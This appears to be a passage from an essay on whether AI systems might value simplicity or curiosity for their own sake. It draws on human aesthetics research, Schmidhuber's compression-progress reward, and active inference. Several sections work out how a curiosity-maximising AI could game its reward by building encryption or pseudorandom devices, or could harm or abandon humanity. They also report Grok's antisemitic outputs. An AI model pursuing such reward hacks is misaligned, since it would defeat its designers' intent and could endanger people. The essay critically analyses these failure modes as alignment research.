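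Another experiment separated ease from the features that usually produce it. People rated circles with strong or weak contrast against their background, shown for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Strong contrast raised the ratings at short exposures but made no difference at 10 seconds, when even a faint circle is easy to see. If people liked contrast in itself, the preference should have been clearest at the longest exposure. Symmetry gave a similar result. People rated the same dot patterns as the best figures when the axis of symmetry was vertical, less good when it was horizontal, and worst when it was diagonal. The patterns contained the same amount of information in every orientation, but people detect vertical symmetry fastest and diagonal symmetry slowest.

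People can also come to like regularities they have only just learned. In one study, people who had looked at letter strings that followed an artificial grammar later preferred new strings that obeyed its rules to strings that broke them. Physical measurements are consistent with the ratings. Easily processed pictures increased activity around the muscle used for smiling within three seconds, before people gave any judgment.

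Many studies find that liking follows an inverted U, rising with complexity up to a point and then falling. Ease alone can't explain this, because people would then like a blank page best. Reber and colleagues explain the low end by expectations. People expect a very simple pattern to be easy and can see why it is, so the ease gives them little pleasure and they give the pattern little credit for it. The pleasure is greatest when something looks difficult and turns out to be easy. This explanation fits the curve, but it was a conjecture added to accommodate a result that the basic theory doesn't predict. Nor do all studies find the curve. According to *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation*, some find that liking falls steadily as complexity increases, and others find that it rises.

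Albrecht and Carbon (2014), in *The Fluency Amplification Model*, challenged the theory more directly. They repeated the experiment with hidden outlines, but used 60 photographs that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Among the most pleasant photographs, a matching outline raised the average rating from 4.99 to 5.08 on a six-point scale. Among the most unpleasant, it lowered the average from 1.68 to 1.60. Across all the photographs, ease had no significant effect.

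Reber and colleagues had anticipated such results, suggesting that easier processing also helps people see whatever is unpleasant in a picture more clearly. Albrecht and Carbon tested that explanation by showing the outlines for 100 milliseconds instead of 7, which should have made the content even clearer, but the effect on unpleasant photographs disappeared. They concluded that ease of processing amplifies whatever reaction people already have. If they are right, people don't like ease for its own sake, and the human precedent is weaker than it looks. But the differences were under a tenth of a point, and only 35 people took part in the first experiment.

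In *Less is more*, Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) tested a physical version of the theory on many more images. They proposed that people like images that the visual system can process with little energy. They used 4,914 photographs of objects and scenes, which 1,118 people had rated for enjoyment. They estimated energy use by counting the active units in VGG19, a neural network trained to recognise images. The more units a photograph activated, the less people tended to enjoy it, with a correlation of −0.16. Of 1,000 untrained networks with the same design, only 18 showed a stronger negative correlation than the trained network, although 396 showed a significant one. When the researchers weighted each layer of the trained network separately, the counts explained 13.3% of the variation in enjoyment.

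Tang and colleagues then looked at brain scans of four people viewing the same photographs. Enjoyment fell as activity rose in most visual areas, but the strongest correlation was only −0.10, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. Some regions outside the visual system showed the opposite pattern. They accept that they haven't shown that energy use causes liking, because energy use may vary along with complexity and other features of an image. They also suspect that quick, passive viewing favours easy images, and that people who stop to think about a picture may judge it differently. Although the network's activity helped to predict what people enjoyed, the network itself didn't enjoy the images.

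### A drive to make sense of things

Processing fluency concerns how easily people see or recognise something. In *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making*, Chater and Loewenstein (2016) give simplicity a more direct role in motivation. They propose that people have a drive to make sense of their experience, comparable to hunger or thirst, and they measure how much sense an experience makes by how briefly it can be described.

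Let K be whatever a person is trying to explain at the moment, and B their background knowledge. The cost of an explanation e is

C(e, K | B) = C(e | B) + C(K | e, B),

the length of the explanation plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. This has the same form as the minimum description length principle. The brain settles on the cheapest explanation it can find, and the amount of sense S that a person has made of K is greater the lower this cost is.

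Sense then enters utility, the quantity that economists assume people try to increase. In one version of the model,

U = a·U_A(V, S) + b·V_R + c·S_R,

where a, b and c are constants. V stands here for how well the person's life seems to be going, and U_A rises with both V and S. The last two terms measure how much new information has just changed V and S, with losses counting for more than equal gains. A parent who learns that a son has been arrested for drug possession may suddenly understand his erratic moods, so S rises while V falls. In the model the gain in sense is worth something to the parent even though the news is bad. It can also be worth giving up other things for, which is why people pay for courses and detectives.

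Chater and Loewenstein use the model to organise findings on curiosity, boredom, art and the avoidance of unwelcome information. This breadth is attractive but makes the model hard to test, because its constants are free parameters and the pleasure people get from understanding a subject also depends on its importance. Still, the model precisely describes a mind that treats finding shorter descriptions as an end. Whether such a mind could arise from a learning bias alone depends on where the drive came from.

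### Whether evolution rewarded the taste

Evolution may have given humans a separate pleasure signal for easy mental processing. If it did, each person's brain is rewarded for ease as it learns, so the human case would be poor evidence that a bias can become a preference without such a reward.

An experiment reviewed by Reber and colleagues supports this objection. People saw pictures after related or unrelated words while ambiguous music played in the background. They preferred the pictures that followed related words even when the experimenters told them the music might affect how easily things came to mind, but the preference disappeared when they were told it might affect their feelings. So the preference seems to depend on a feeling that ease produces, not on ease alone. A system could process some things more easily than others without having that feeling.

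Chater and Loewenstein make the same distinction. In their theory, people make sense of what they see and hear automatically, much as they blink or keep their balance, and need no motivation to do it. They think evolution added a drive to seek out the information these automatic processes need. They compare this arrangement to the control of body temperature. Blood flow and sweating adjust by themselves, but when that isn't enough, feeling hot makes a person get up and turn on the air conditioner. The automatic part corresponds to a simplicity bias, and a neural network with that bias would not necessarily have the drive.

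The precedent still partly holds. Evolution selected for reproduction, not for pleasure in symmetry, yet it produced creatures that enjoy patterns whether or not this helps them reproduce. A process that optimises for one thing can therefore produce minds that value another. But the comparison with AI is weaker because of how evolution did this. Marklund and colleagues cite work on evolved rewards, according to which rewarding a means, such as food or play, speeds up learning. Genes can't direct an animal's every action, so it helps if the animal has inner rewards to learn from during its life. Gradient descent adjusts a network's behaviour directly, which makes an inner reward of this kind less necessary. An AI that had to keep learning long after its weights stopped changing would be closer to the human case.

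Animals and image networks also face different pressures to save energy. Tang and colleagues note that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and the visual system uses about 44% of that. An animal that avoided needless processing would have had more energy for other things. A standard image network performs the same calculations on every picture, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street, so there is no extra effort for training to penalise. An agent would be more likely to develop a pleasure in ease if its developers penalised it for thinking time.

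The biologists Enquist and Arak ran computer simulations with no pleasure signal. They evolved small neural networks that had to recognise a coloured pattern in any position or orientation. The patterns evolved too, and the ones the networks recognised best survived. Symmetrical patterns did best, which Enquist and Arak took as a sign that any visual system that has to recognise objects from different angles has a hidden preference for symmetry.

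Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of ‘Hidden Preferences’ in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and got the same result. They noticed that the original had turned the patterns only in steps of 90 degrees, which favours designs that look the same after a quarter turn. When they used steps of 22.5 degrees, the patterns became much more uniform in colour. Even patterns that started out perfectly symmetrical lost their design too. The hidden preference was for uniform colour, and the symmetry had come from the way the experimenters turned the patterns.

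In Bullock and Cliff's simulations, a need to recognise things was enough to create a bias toward regularity that nobody had rewarded for its own sake. But "preference" here means only that a network responded more strongly to some patterns than to others. The networks couldn't alter the patterns or choose which ones to look at. The patterns grew uniform because the simulation kept whichever ones the networks recognised best, so the bias made their world simpler without any agent wanting this to happen.

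### Simple explanations and a simple world

Even if people do have a taste for simplicity, it might be a taste for simple explanations rather than for a simple world. A physicist who loves short equations may want a universe full of varied things for those equations to explain. *A Desire for Parsimony* argues that people have a basic desire for economy in understanding. It lists the sudden click of an insight and the beauty people see in wilderness as signs of that desire, though a forest is far from orderly.

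Scientists are the clearest examples of people who still value simplicity when it is no longer useful. They value it in a theory partly as a sign that the theory is true. Reber and colleagues repeat a remark by the mathematician Hermann Weyl that he tried to unite the true with the beautiful, but when he had to choose, he "usually chose the beautiful". Weyl became convinced that his gauge theory was wrong as an account of gravitation but kept it for its beauty. Its mathematics was later used in quantum electrodynamics. If beauty had mattered to him only as a guide to truth, he would have had no reason to keep the theory. But his preference was about theories, and it gave him no reason to change the things they described.

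Chater and Loewenstein's model shows how a taste for making sense of things could overlap with a taste for simple things. Suppose someone needs 65 bits to describe a 64-bit string. If they notice that it only repeats 01, they have made sense of it, and the description falls to 9 bits. They could also get a 9-bit description by discarding a string with no pattern and looking at a repeating one instead. The term S alone is equally high in both cases. The term S_R compares explanations of the same material before and after new information, so it rewards the discovery but not the swap.

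An agent that valued only S_R would want puzzles and would have nothing to gain in a world without them. An agent that valued S could do well by making its surroundings easier to describe. Chater and Loewenstein give people both terms, and they accept a mild form of the second result. Since people can't choose how their brains will interpret what they see, the surest way for them to make sense of their lives is to live in a way that makes sense. Other goals limit this, and so do expectations. For example, people don't go to a museum to enjoy the blank wall between the paintings. People also have limited power to simplify what happens to them. An AI that valued S, had few competing goals and could control more of its surroundings would have a motive and the means to make them simpler.

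## The view that curiosity and compression are good values for an AI

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, wants to reward AI systems for getting better at describing what they have already seen. He argues that an agent with this reward would explore, do science and make art. Elon Musk has proposed, more loosely, making AI curious for safety reasons, because he thinks a superintelligence that was curious enough would want to keep humanity around. Both want designers to instill such tastes deliberately, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares discuss them as accidents of training.

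### A reward for saving bits

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber describes an agent with two parts. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts observations, keeps looking for a shorter code for everything the agent has seen and done. A controller chooses the agent's actions and learns from a reward it gets whenever the compressor improves.

Let h be the history so far, and C(p, h) the number of bits that a compressor p needs to encode it. When the agent replaces an old compressor with a better one, it earns

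r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Suppose the history is a million bits long and the old compressor encodes it in 800,000. If the new one needs only 600,000, the agent gets a reward of 200,000. If 500,000 bits is the best it can ever do, it can get another 100,000 from this history, and after that it has to see something new to get any more reward.

It is important that both terms use the same history. If a designer instead rewarded the agent for lowering the average number of bits per observation, the agent could sit in a dark room. A million bits of blackness would add only about 20 bits to its code, so the average would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 although the agent had learned nothing. Under Schmidhuber's formula, the agent gets no reward in the dark once it can predict the dark, because the old compressor encodes the blackness as briefly as the new one does.

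Random static earns no reward either, because a million bits of it take about a million bits to encode, however long an agent studies them. Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, rewarded prediction error, which static produces endlessly, so the following year he switched to rewarding improvement in prediction.

### Beauty, interest and two opposite worlds

Schmidhuber calls an observation beautiful to an observer to the extent that the observer can encode it briefly. Someone who has seen many faces may store a typical face and encode each new one by how it differs, so a face close to the typical one takes few bits and counts as beautiful. Interest is the rate at which beauty increases as the observer finds shorter codes, so it ends when the code stops getting shorter. A face that holds no more surprises becomes boring, he writes, "even in the eyes of those who think it is beautiful".

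An AI could value either beauty or interest, and the two values would lead it to want opposite kinds of world. If it valued beauty in this sense, it would have a terminal preference for an orderly world that it could describe in a few bits, and it would want that world to stay as it was. If it valued interest, it would soon tire of that world and want a steady supply of things that it could not yet predict but could learn to predict. The two values correspond to the terms S and S_R in Chater and Loewenstein's model of human motivation.

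The two AIs would be hard to tell apart while they worked on a fixed set of data, since both would look for a shorter code for it. They would behave differently once they could choose which data to look at next, or change the data.

### Science, songs and juggling

Schmidhuber's favourite example of compression progress is Newton's law of gravity. The law takes a few symbols to write down, and it saves bits on every recording of a falling apple. Einstein's theory saved more because it accounted for observations that Newton's law predicted slightly wrong. An agent that wanted such savings would have a reason to design experiments whose results followed laws it hadn't found yet.

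He explains art and jokes the same way. An artist combines familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately, and the pleasure comes from noticing the connection. When he taught himself to juggle three balls, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned each time he got a little better.

The theory also offers an explanation for the inverted U in people's liking for complexity. A listener gains most from a song whose pattern she can learn but hasn't yet. She won't want one she has just heard ten times, or one whose rhythm and harmony are wholly strange to her. The best mixture of order and surprise therefore depends on what she already knows. Schmidhuber says that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg more than those who haven't.

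Most of this evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledges. He suggests experiments to test whether people feel the greatest reward when their predictions are improving fastest, and whether the reward disappears when the predictions are perfect. Even if both are true, a machine with the same reward might not make what people make, because its compressor would start from different knowledge and different things would be easy for it.

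The paper is also more modest about goals than Schmidhuber's critics suggest. It adds the curiosity reward to an outside reward for solving some task. Schmidhuber says a powerful enough general learner would discover when curiosity helps, but an agent with limited computing power should have the drive built in to save time. He assumes that better explanations of the past can only help, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". These arguments support curiosity as a means, but leave open whether it would make a good final goal. The best-known argument about that began with an audience question at a conference.

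### Encrypting a row of ones

Schmidhuber spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an Arbital entry, he proposed that the best and most moral utility function for an AI, the score it tries to maximize, was its gain in compressing what it senses. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with this goal would score higher by building devices that encrypt highly regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. He retold the story in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Both versions come from the critics' side, and neither gives Schmidhuber's answer. The talk's title, as an attendee reported it in Discover, mentions curiosity, art, science and humour but not morality, so Schmidhuber may have claimed less than his critics remember.

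Anyone can work through the objection from the formula, without relying on what he said. Suppose a device takes a million ones and encrypts them with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like coin tosses, and the agent needs a million bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the million bits with a decryption program, the key, and the instruction "write a million ones". If the program takes 5,000 bits and the instruction 20, the new code is 5,276 bits long and the agent earns a reward of about 995,000. In the next round it already has the program, so it needs only 276 bits for the new stream and earns more than 999,700.

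No source of data could give the agent much more reward, because an agent can't save more bits over its lifetime than it has observed, and this device reaches about 99.97% of that limit. Real experiments yield far less. A film of falling apples contains camera flicker that no law of physics will compress, and much that the agent could already predict. The device also works as fast as its hardware allows, whereas the next discovery like Newton's may be centuries away.

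The agent learns almost nothing from this. It may have built the device itself, in which case it already knew how the encryption worked and that the encrypted data was all ones. The only new information is the key, which is the result of 256 coin tosses.

According to *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber compared the options that occurred to him, saw that science and art scored well on his measure, and concluded that an AI would choose them. But the AI would search a larger set of options. The entry suggests that people looking for ways to achieve a goal tend to think of ways they would like, so Schmidhuber didn't think of options involving encryption, which are worthless by his own standards.

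How often the trick earns a reward depends on what the designer counts as an improvement. Suppose the compressor reads the whole history before encoding any of it, and already contains a routine that tries every string it finds as a key. It will then decode the next stream as soon as the key appears, without having improved. The old and new codes will have the same length, so the agent will get no reward. A designer could insist on this kind of scoring, but the agent could respond by building devices that use a different cipher each time, so that there was always some small new thing to learn. *Unforeseen maximum* predicts that when a designer rules out one bad option with a patch, the next-best option will often be closely related to it.

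### Looks's two caveats

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Moshe Looks, then at Google, makes a similar objection that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. He replaces the cipher with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. A seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. With n = 30, that is just over a billion bits, and an agent that learns the seed can recode the sequence in about 30 bits plus the fixed length of the generator. By choosing a larger n, the agent can make its compression progress as large as it likes.

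Looks then argues that this would fail if the agent counted only the length of its code and ignored how long the code takes to run. The agent could store the first few dozen bits of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces those bits. This is about as short as storing the seed, so finding the seed saves nothing. If the agent adds a small penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time, the seed saves about log n bits, or around five in this example. So the objection disappears for an agent with unlimited computing power and nearly disappears for one that slightly penalizes running time.

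But a real agent would have to carry out the search. An ordinary computer can try every 30-bit seed, but no computer could try every 256-bit key. Schmidhuber designed his reward for agents with limited computing power, and Looks points out that these are the agents the objection applies to.

He proposes weighting compression progress by what the data is about. Bits saved on books or human faces would count, but bits saved on pseudorandom sequences would not. He thinks people already do this, which is why they care much more about other people's relationships than about most equally compressible things. He admits that the weighted principle is less elegant, and it also loses much of the original's appeal. The original formula fitted on one line because it treated every bit alike, whereas a list of what deserves to be understood would run into the problem described on Arbital, that nobody can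 write down human values in general briefly.

The second caveat concerns patience. Standard agents discount a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, but people and many animals come closer to dividing it by 1 + t. Someone offered 6 units of pleasure now or 10 in two days would then value the later reward at 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and take the 6. If both offers were five days further off, the values would be 6/6 = 1 and 10/8 = 1.25, so they would prefer to wait for the 10. Once the five days had passed, they would switch back to the 6. An agent that discounts by γᵗ never reverses its preference this way, because delaying both rewards equally leaves the ratio of their values unchanged.

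Looks thinks this shapes human art. Left to themselves, people would take the quick insights first and spoil the rest, so they prefer works that control the pace, such as a detective story that withholds the murderer's name until the last chapter. An AI with ordinary discounting wouldn't need that help. It might make as much compression progress from a plot summary and a list of clues, and if it wrote for its own enjoyment, it would have little reason to write novels.

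### Whether the objection reaches the value itself

A defender could say that the encryption device only shows the danger of maximising things. Exercise is good for people, but someone who ran day and night would die of it. The defender could likewise hold that understanding the world is worth having for its own sake, even though nobody should build a machine to maximise some measure of it.

This is partly right. *Unforeseen maximum* lists "mild optimization" as a possible remedy, meaning that the AI stops when it has done well enough. An AI satisfied with 200,000 bits a day would have no reason to convert galaxies into encryption devices. But it could get its 200,000 bits from a year's work in a laboratory or from a single short stream of encrypted 1s, and its goal would give it no reason to prefer the laboratory. *Unforeseen maximum* also concedes that, under mild optimization in general,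 a plan that scores well enough may still be worth little. Mixing the reward with others has a similar weakness. If the agent adds its curiosity reward to its reward for fetching medicine, a device that produces a million bits a second will outweigh the medicine unless the designer makes the curiosity reward very small or caps it.

So the measure is flawed whether or not anyone maximises it, because a hidden row of ones counts as much under it, bit for bit, as the law of gravity. The objection therefore refutes the claim that compression progress is what makes discovery valuable, but not the older idea that discovery is valuable. A physicist who holds that idea would see that the device contained nothing to discover and return to their research. An AI would also need a way to recognise when there is nothing to discover, and compression progress doesn't provide one.

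The device also complicates the contrast between the two worlds. Taken literally, valuing compression progress would lead an AI to want a world full of hidden repetition, rather than the world of learnable novelty it seemed to want. The repetitive world would be orderly in the technical sense, because its contents would have a very short description for anyone who held the keys, but it would look like static to everyone else.

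### An AI that finds people interesting

Musk presented curiosity as a safety measure when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his argument that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good could easily flip into the opposite.

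Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, likes the idea but thinks it would be a disaster. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or want some of each for a control group. It might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. It would also eventually finish studying humans and move on to other experiments, as researchers did after building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen.

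This last point is a particular problem for compression progress. The agent leaves the dark room because its reward stops once it has learned all it can there, and it would leave humanity for the same reason. A defender could answer that people keep producing new things, and that a civilisation spread across several planets would produce more of them. That may be so, but Musk compares humanity with an empty planet, while an AI would compare it with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way of producing truths. If the AI counted truths in bits saved, at least one more efficient way is already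 known.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could train an AI to have the right kind of curiosity. If a company rewarded every act that looked curious, the AI might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons because it wanted to understand the universe. But it might do the same things because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and later realise that an empty solar system is the easiest one to be certain about. Or it might define curiosity through complexity and end up preferring random noise to people. Schmidhuber's formula rules out the noise, but Alexander also guessed that most formal definitions of curiosity have some boring thing that satisfies them better than anything we would find interesting. The encryption device is one example.

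Alexander's remaining objection is that an AI that is simply curious from the start has no reason to stop if it starts dissecting people, whereas an AI that follows orders can be told to be curious and later told to stop. He sees little evidence for Musk's worry that an AI's values could flip, and notes that if the worry were sound, a curious AI could also flip, into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

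### Interesting to whom

Schmidhuber's recent work makes it harder to assume that a machine would find people interesting. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study AI systems that improve themselves by learning from material they generate. Such a system has to choose what to study before it spends the computing time, but the 2008 formula measures interest only afterwards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interest as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort.

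They find that the best predictor of future progress is how recently the last progress occurred. Under two broad assumptions about the source of the data, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with how much more complex a model the agent has tried since its last success. Leaving aside some correction terms, each extra bit of complexity without success halves the chance, so ten bits reduce it to about one in a thousand. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Their experiments with three very simple kinds of computer show the same trend, which is useful support because the theorem translates complexity into running times mostly too long for any physical machine.

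How much more progress an agent expects also depends on where it assumes its data comes from. It might assume that the data was typed at random, or that it was produced by randomly typed programs, which favours data with short descriptions. If the gap between the length of the agent's current code and the complexity it has already searched is 101 bits, another breakthrough is about 100 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. Under a third assumption, which penalises programs that take long to run, the agent expects almost no further progress, as if it would already have found any regularity worth finding.

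A curious AI that followed this rule would study people for as long as they had recently taught it something, and lose interest after a period of learning nothing from them. The same rule would keep it interested in the encryption device, since it would never go long without a reward from it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also say that what produces learning progress for a human may not do so for a machine, which has a different architecture and different knowledge. They discuss OMNI, a practical method similar to Looks's weighting, which uses a language model to judge what people would find worth learning. They accept that it works, but doubt that it will generalise to areas where human intuition doesn't help. They think a fully autonomous system would need to judge what is worth learning by its own potential for progress. They allow that humans and AIs might one day converge on a shared idea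 of what is interesting. They recommend curiosity as a way for AI systems to keep improving, but do not argue that it would make them good.

### Musk and xAI since 2025

xAI's main public trouble has been with getting its chatbot, Grok, to behave as the company wants. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations. Musk said that changing the instructions hadn't been enough and that the trouble lay in the underlying model. For Yudkowsky and Soares, this confirms that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, and that training an AI for truth-seeking won't make it care about truth. The episode does count against any plan that depends on choosing an AI's values precisely. It says little about what a curious AI would do, because xAI had changed some written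 instructions and had not trained Grok on a reward for curiosity.

Musk still held this view in an October 2026 podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which TMTPost published as a Chinese transcript, *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"). He called truth-seeking and curiosity the most important foundations for an AI, and said a curious AI would foster humanity to see how it turned out. He also warned that making an AI lie or accept contradictions could drive it mad. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed an earlier 2026 interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (Zvi, 2026) and judged Musk "more confused than ever about alignment".

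Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone. He told Isaacson that an AI a million times more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. He also suggested that AI companies let their competitors test each new model for a week before its release, a precaution that doesn't depend on the model's curiosity.

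## The view that preferences are a kind of expectation

Schmidhuber's agent has a model of the world and a separate reward for improving it. In active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, an agent needs no separate reward. It expects to observe certain things, such as a full stomach, and acts to bring them about. Some supporters conclude that a desire is a kind of prediction. If they are right, a bias in what an agent expects could also be a bias in what it pursues.

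### Making predictions come true

An active inference agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world produce what it observes. The agent tries to keep its surprise low. It usually can't calculate surprise exactly, because it would have to add up every possible hidden cause, so it minimises a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than the surprise:

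F = −log P(o) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)].

The first term is the surprise at an observation o. In the second, Q(s) is the agent's current guess about the hidden state s, P(s|o) is the best guess its model allows, and D measures how far apart the two are. The agent can shrink the second term by improving its guess, which is perception. To shrink the first without changing its model, it has to act so that it observes something else.

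"Surprise" has an unusual meaning here. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, define a surprising observation as one that is both unexpected and undesirable. They give the example of a person whose body temperature is 35°C. That reading is predictable after an hour in cold water, but it still counts as surprising because the person's model assigns a higher probability to a warmer body.

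In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. When a prediction fails, the agent can change either the prediction or the world. Its choice depends on precision, which is the confidence it places in the prediction relative to the evidence. A child's view of herself as good at maths is something like a goal. If she finds that she isn't very good and revises that view, it has become more like a belief. The handshake robot, which revised its expectation either freely or hardly at all, worked on the same principle.

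According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, predictions about basic bodily needs have high precision from birth, while other predictions gain it through repetition or from parents and peers. On this account, a robot that had straightened shelves ten thousand times might come to expect straight shelves so strongly that it would move the books rather than revise its expectation.

### A preference written as a probability

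To plan ahead, the agent scores each possible plan by its expected free energy. One common form is

G = E[−log₂ P(o)] − E[information gain],

where E is the average over what the agent thinks the plan will lead to. P(o) is now the prior preference, the probability that the agent assigns in advance to observing o, whatever plan it follows. The first term measures how far the outcomes fall short of the preferred ones, and the second how much the agent would learn. The agent favours plans with a low G.

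Suppose a robot's prior preference gives tidy rooms a probability of 0.9 and untidy rooms 0.1. Seeing a tidy room then costs −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, and seeing an untidy one costs −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits. The robot can enter the kitchen, which it knows to be tidy nine times in ten, at random. Or it can enter a spare room it has never seen, which is equally likely to be always tidy or always untidy. The kitchen costs

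0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

and has nothing to teach. The spare room costs about 1.74 bits on average, but one look settles which kind of room it is. That is worth 1 bit, so G is 0.74 and the robot chooses the kitchen.

With a weaker preference of 0.7 for tidy and 0.3 for untidy, the kitchen scores 0.64 and the spare room scores 1.13 − 1 = 0.13, so the robot goes to look in the spare room. If it finds the room untidy, it has nothing more to learn there and another visit would score 1.74, so it returns to the kitchen.

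This robot seeks out tidy rooms even though they serve no further purpose, and it would also straighten shelves if it could. Its preference for order is terminal and consists only of two probabilities.

### The dark room

If an agent wants only low surprise, it seems it should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Animals don't do this. The philosopher Colin Klein, quoted in Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem*, replies that hunger can't explain why, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

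Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, separates the variability of what an agent senses from its surprise relative to the agent's model. A dark room has no variability, but it is surprising to a creature with a fixed model that expects light 90% of the time. In the dark, its surprise is 3.32 bits at every moment, compared with an average of 0.47 bits in a place where it is light 90% of the time, so it will leave the room as soon as it can. Darkness is unsurprising to animals that evolved to live in caves. Evolution gives expectations of food, light and change to creatures that need these things to survive.

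This works only if the creature keeps expecting light. Suppose it begins as though it had seen light nine times and darkness once, and updates its expectations by counting. After 990 more moments of darkness, it expects darkness with probability 991/1,000, and the dark room produces only about 0.01 bits of surprise. So some expectations have to resist evidence. Sun and Firestone doubt that any fixed prediction could serve this purpose. Even a plausible candidate, "I drink water when I'm thirsty," is false of people who are fasting or on hunger strike. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the hunger striker's political expectations have temporarily gained more precision than the bodily ones.

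A second answer relies on the information-gain term. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising prediction error over the long run must reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if exploring temporarily raises its error. The agent leaves a dark room because it can learn little there. It needs no inborn expectation of light, and its drive to explore follows from the mathematics without a separate bonus.

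This explains why an ignorant agent would leave, but not what an agent would do once it had learned everything it could. The second term would then be zero, and the agent's choice would depend only on its prior preferences, as it did when the robot returned to the kitchen. If the agent preferred all observations equally, the dark room would score the same as every other place.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that "the long run" could mean a day or a lifetime. They add that people replay songs they know by heart, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip, though neither is likely to improve anyone's future predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They regard the free-energy principle, the broader idea behind active inference, as a framework for generating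 testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

### Whether the priors do all the work

Sun and Firestone imagine a more comfortable dark room, with a drip that supplies nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the temperature right. The room meets every bodily expectation, but most people would still want to leave. A defender can add that people also expect to see their friends and go for walks. But then the defender seems to need a prediction for every desire people were already known to have. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, an explanation that could be given for any behaviour.

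Christopher Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, illustrates the problem with four camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities to pixels in different ways. When a pink blob appears in view, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another treats blobs as normal and does nothing. A third expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture, so it wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The fourth identifies the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees.

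The robot with the flag has something close to a taste for regular patterns, which came from how its model assigned probabilities to pixels. This supports the idea that a bias in a model can direct behaviour. It also shows that the instruction to minimise surprise determines little about behaviour by itself, since the same instruction made another robot run away.

Friston replies that only one of the robots would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, answers that someone still has to specify the robots' job and the period over which to average. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, traces the charge of triviality to this appeal to deep expectations selected by evolution. For animals, biologists can at least check claims about these expectations against what a species needs to survive.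 An artificial agent may have no evolutionary history, and a designer who wanted a robot that liked tartan could give it the right probabilities.

### How preferences get into the model

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, examine the step that turns expectations into actions. An active inference agent starts with a model of what is likely to happen and a separate distribution that encodes its preferences, and the two must be combined before it can act. They find two main ways to combine them in the literature, neither of which follows from first principles, and their simulations show that different versions can behave very differently.

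One way to combine the two distributions is to multiply them. The result is a special case of an older method in machine learning, in which the logarithm of the preferred probability is the reward. This version of active inference therefore still has a reward, although it doesn't use the word. In the example above, a preference of 0.9 to 0.1 means that the reward is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 higher for tidy rooms than for untidy ones.

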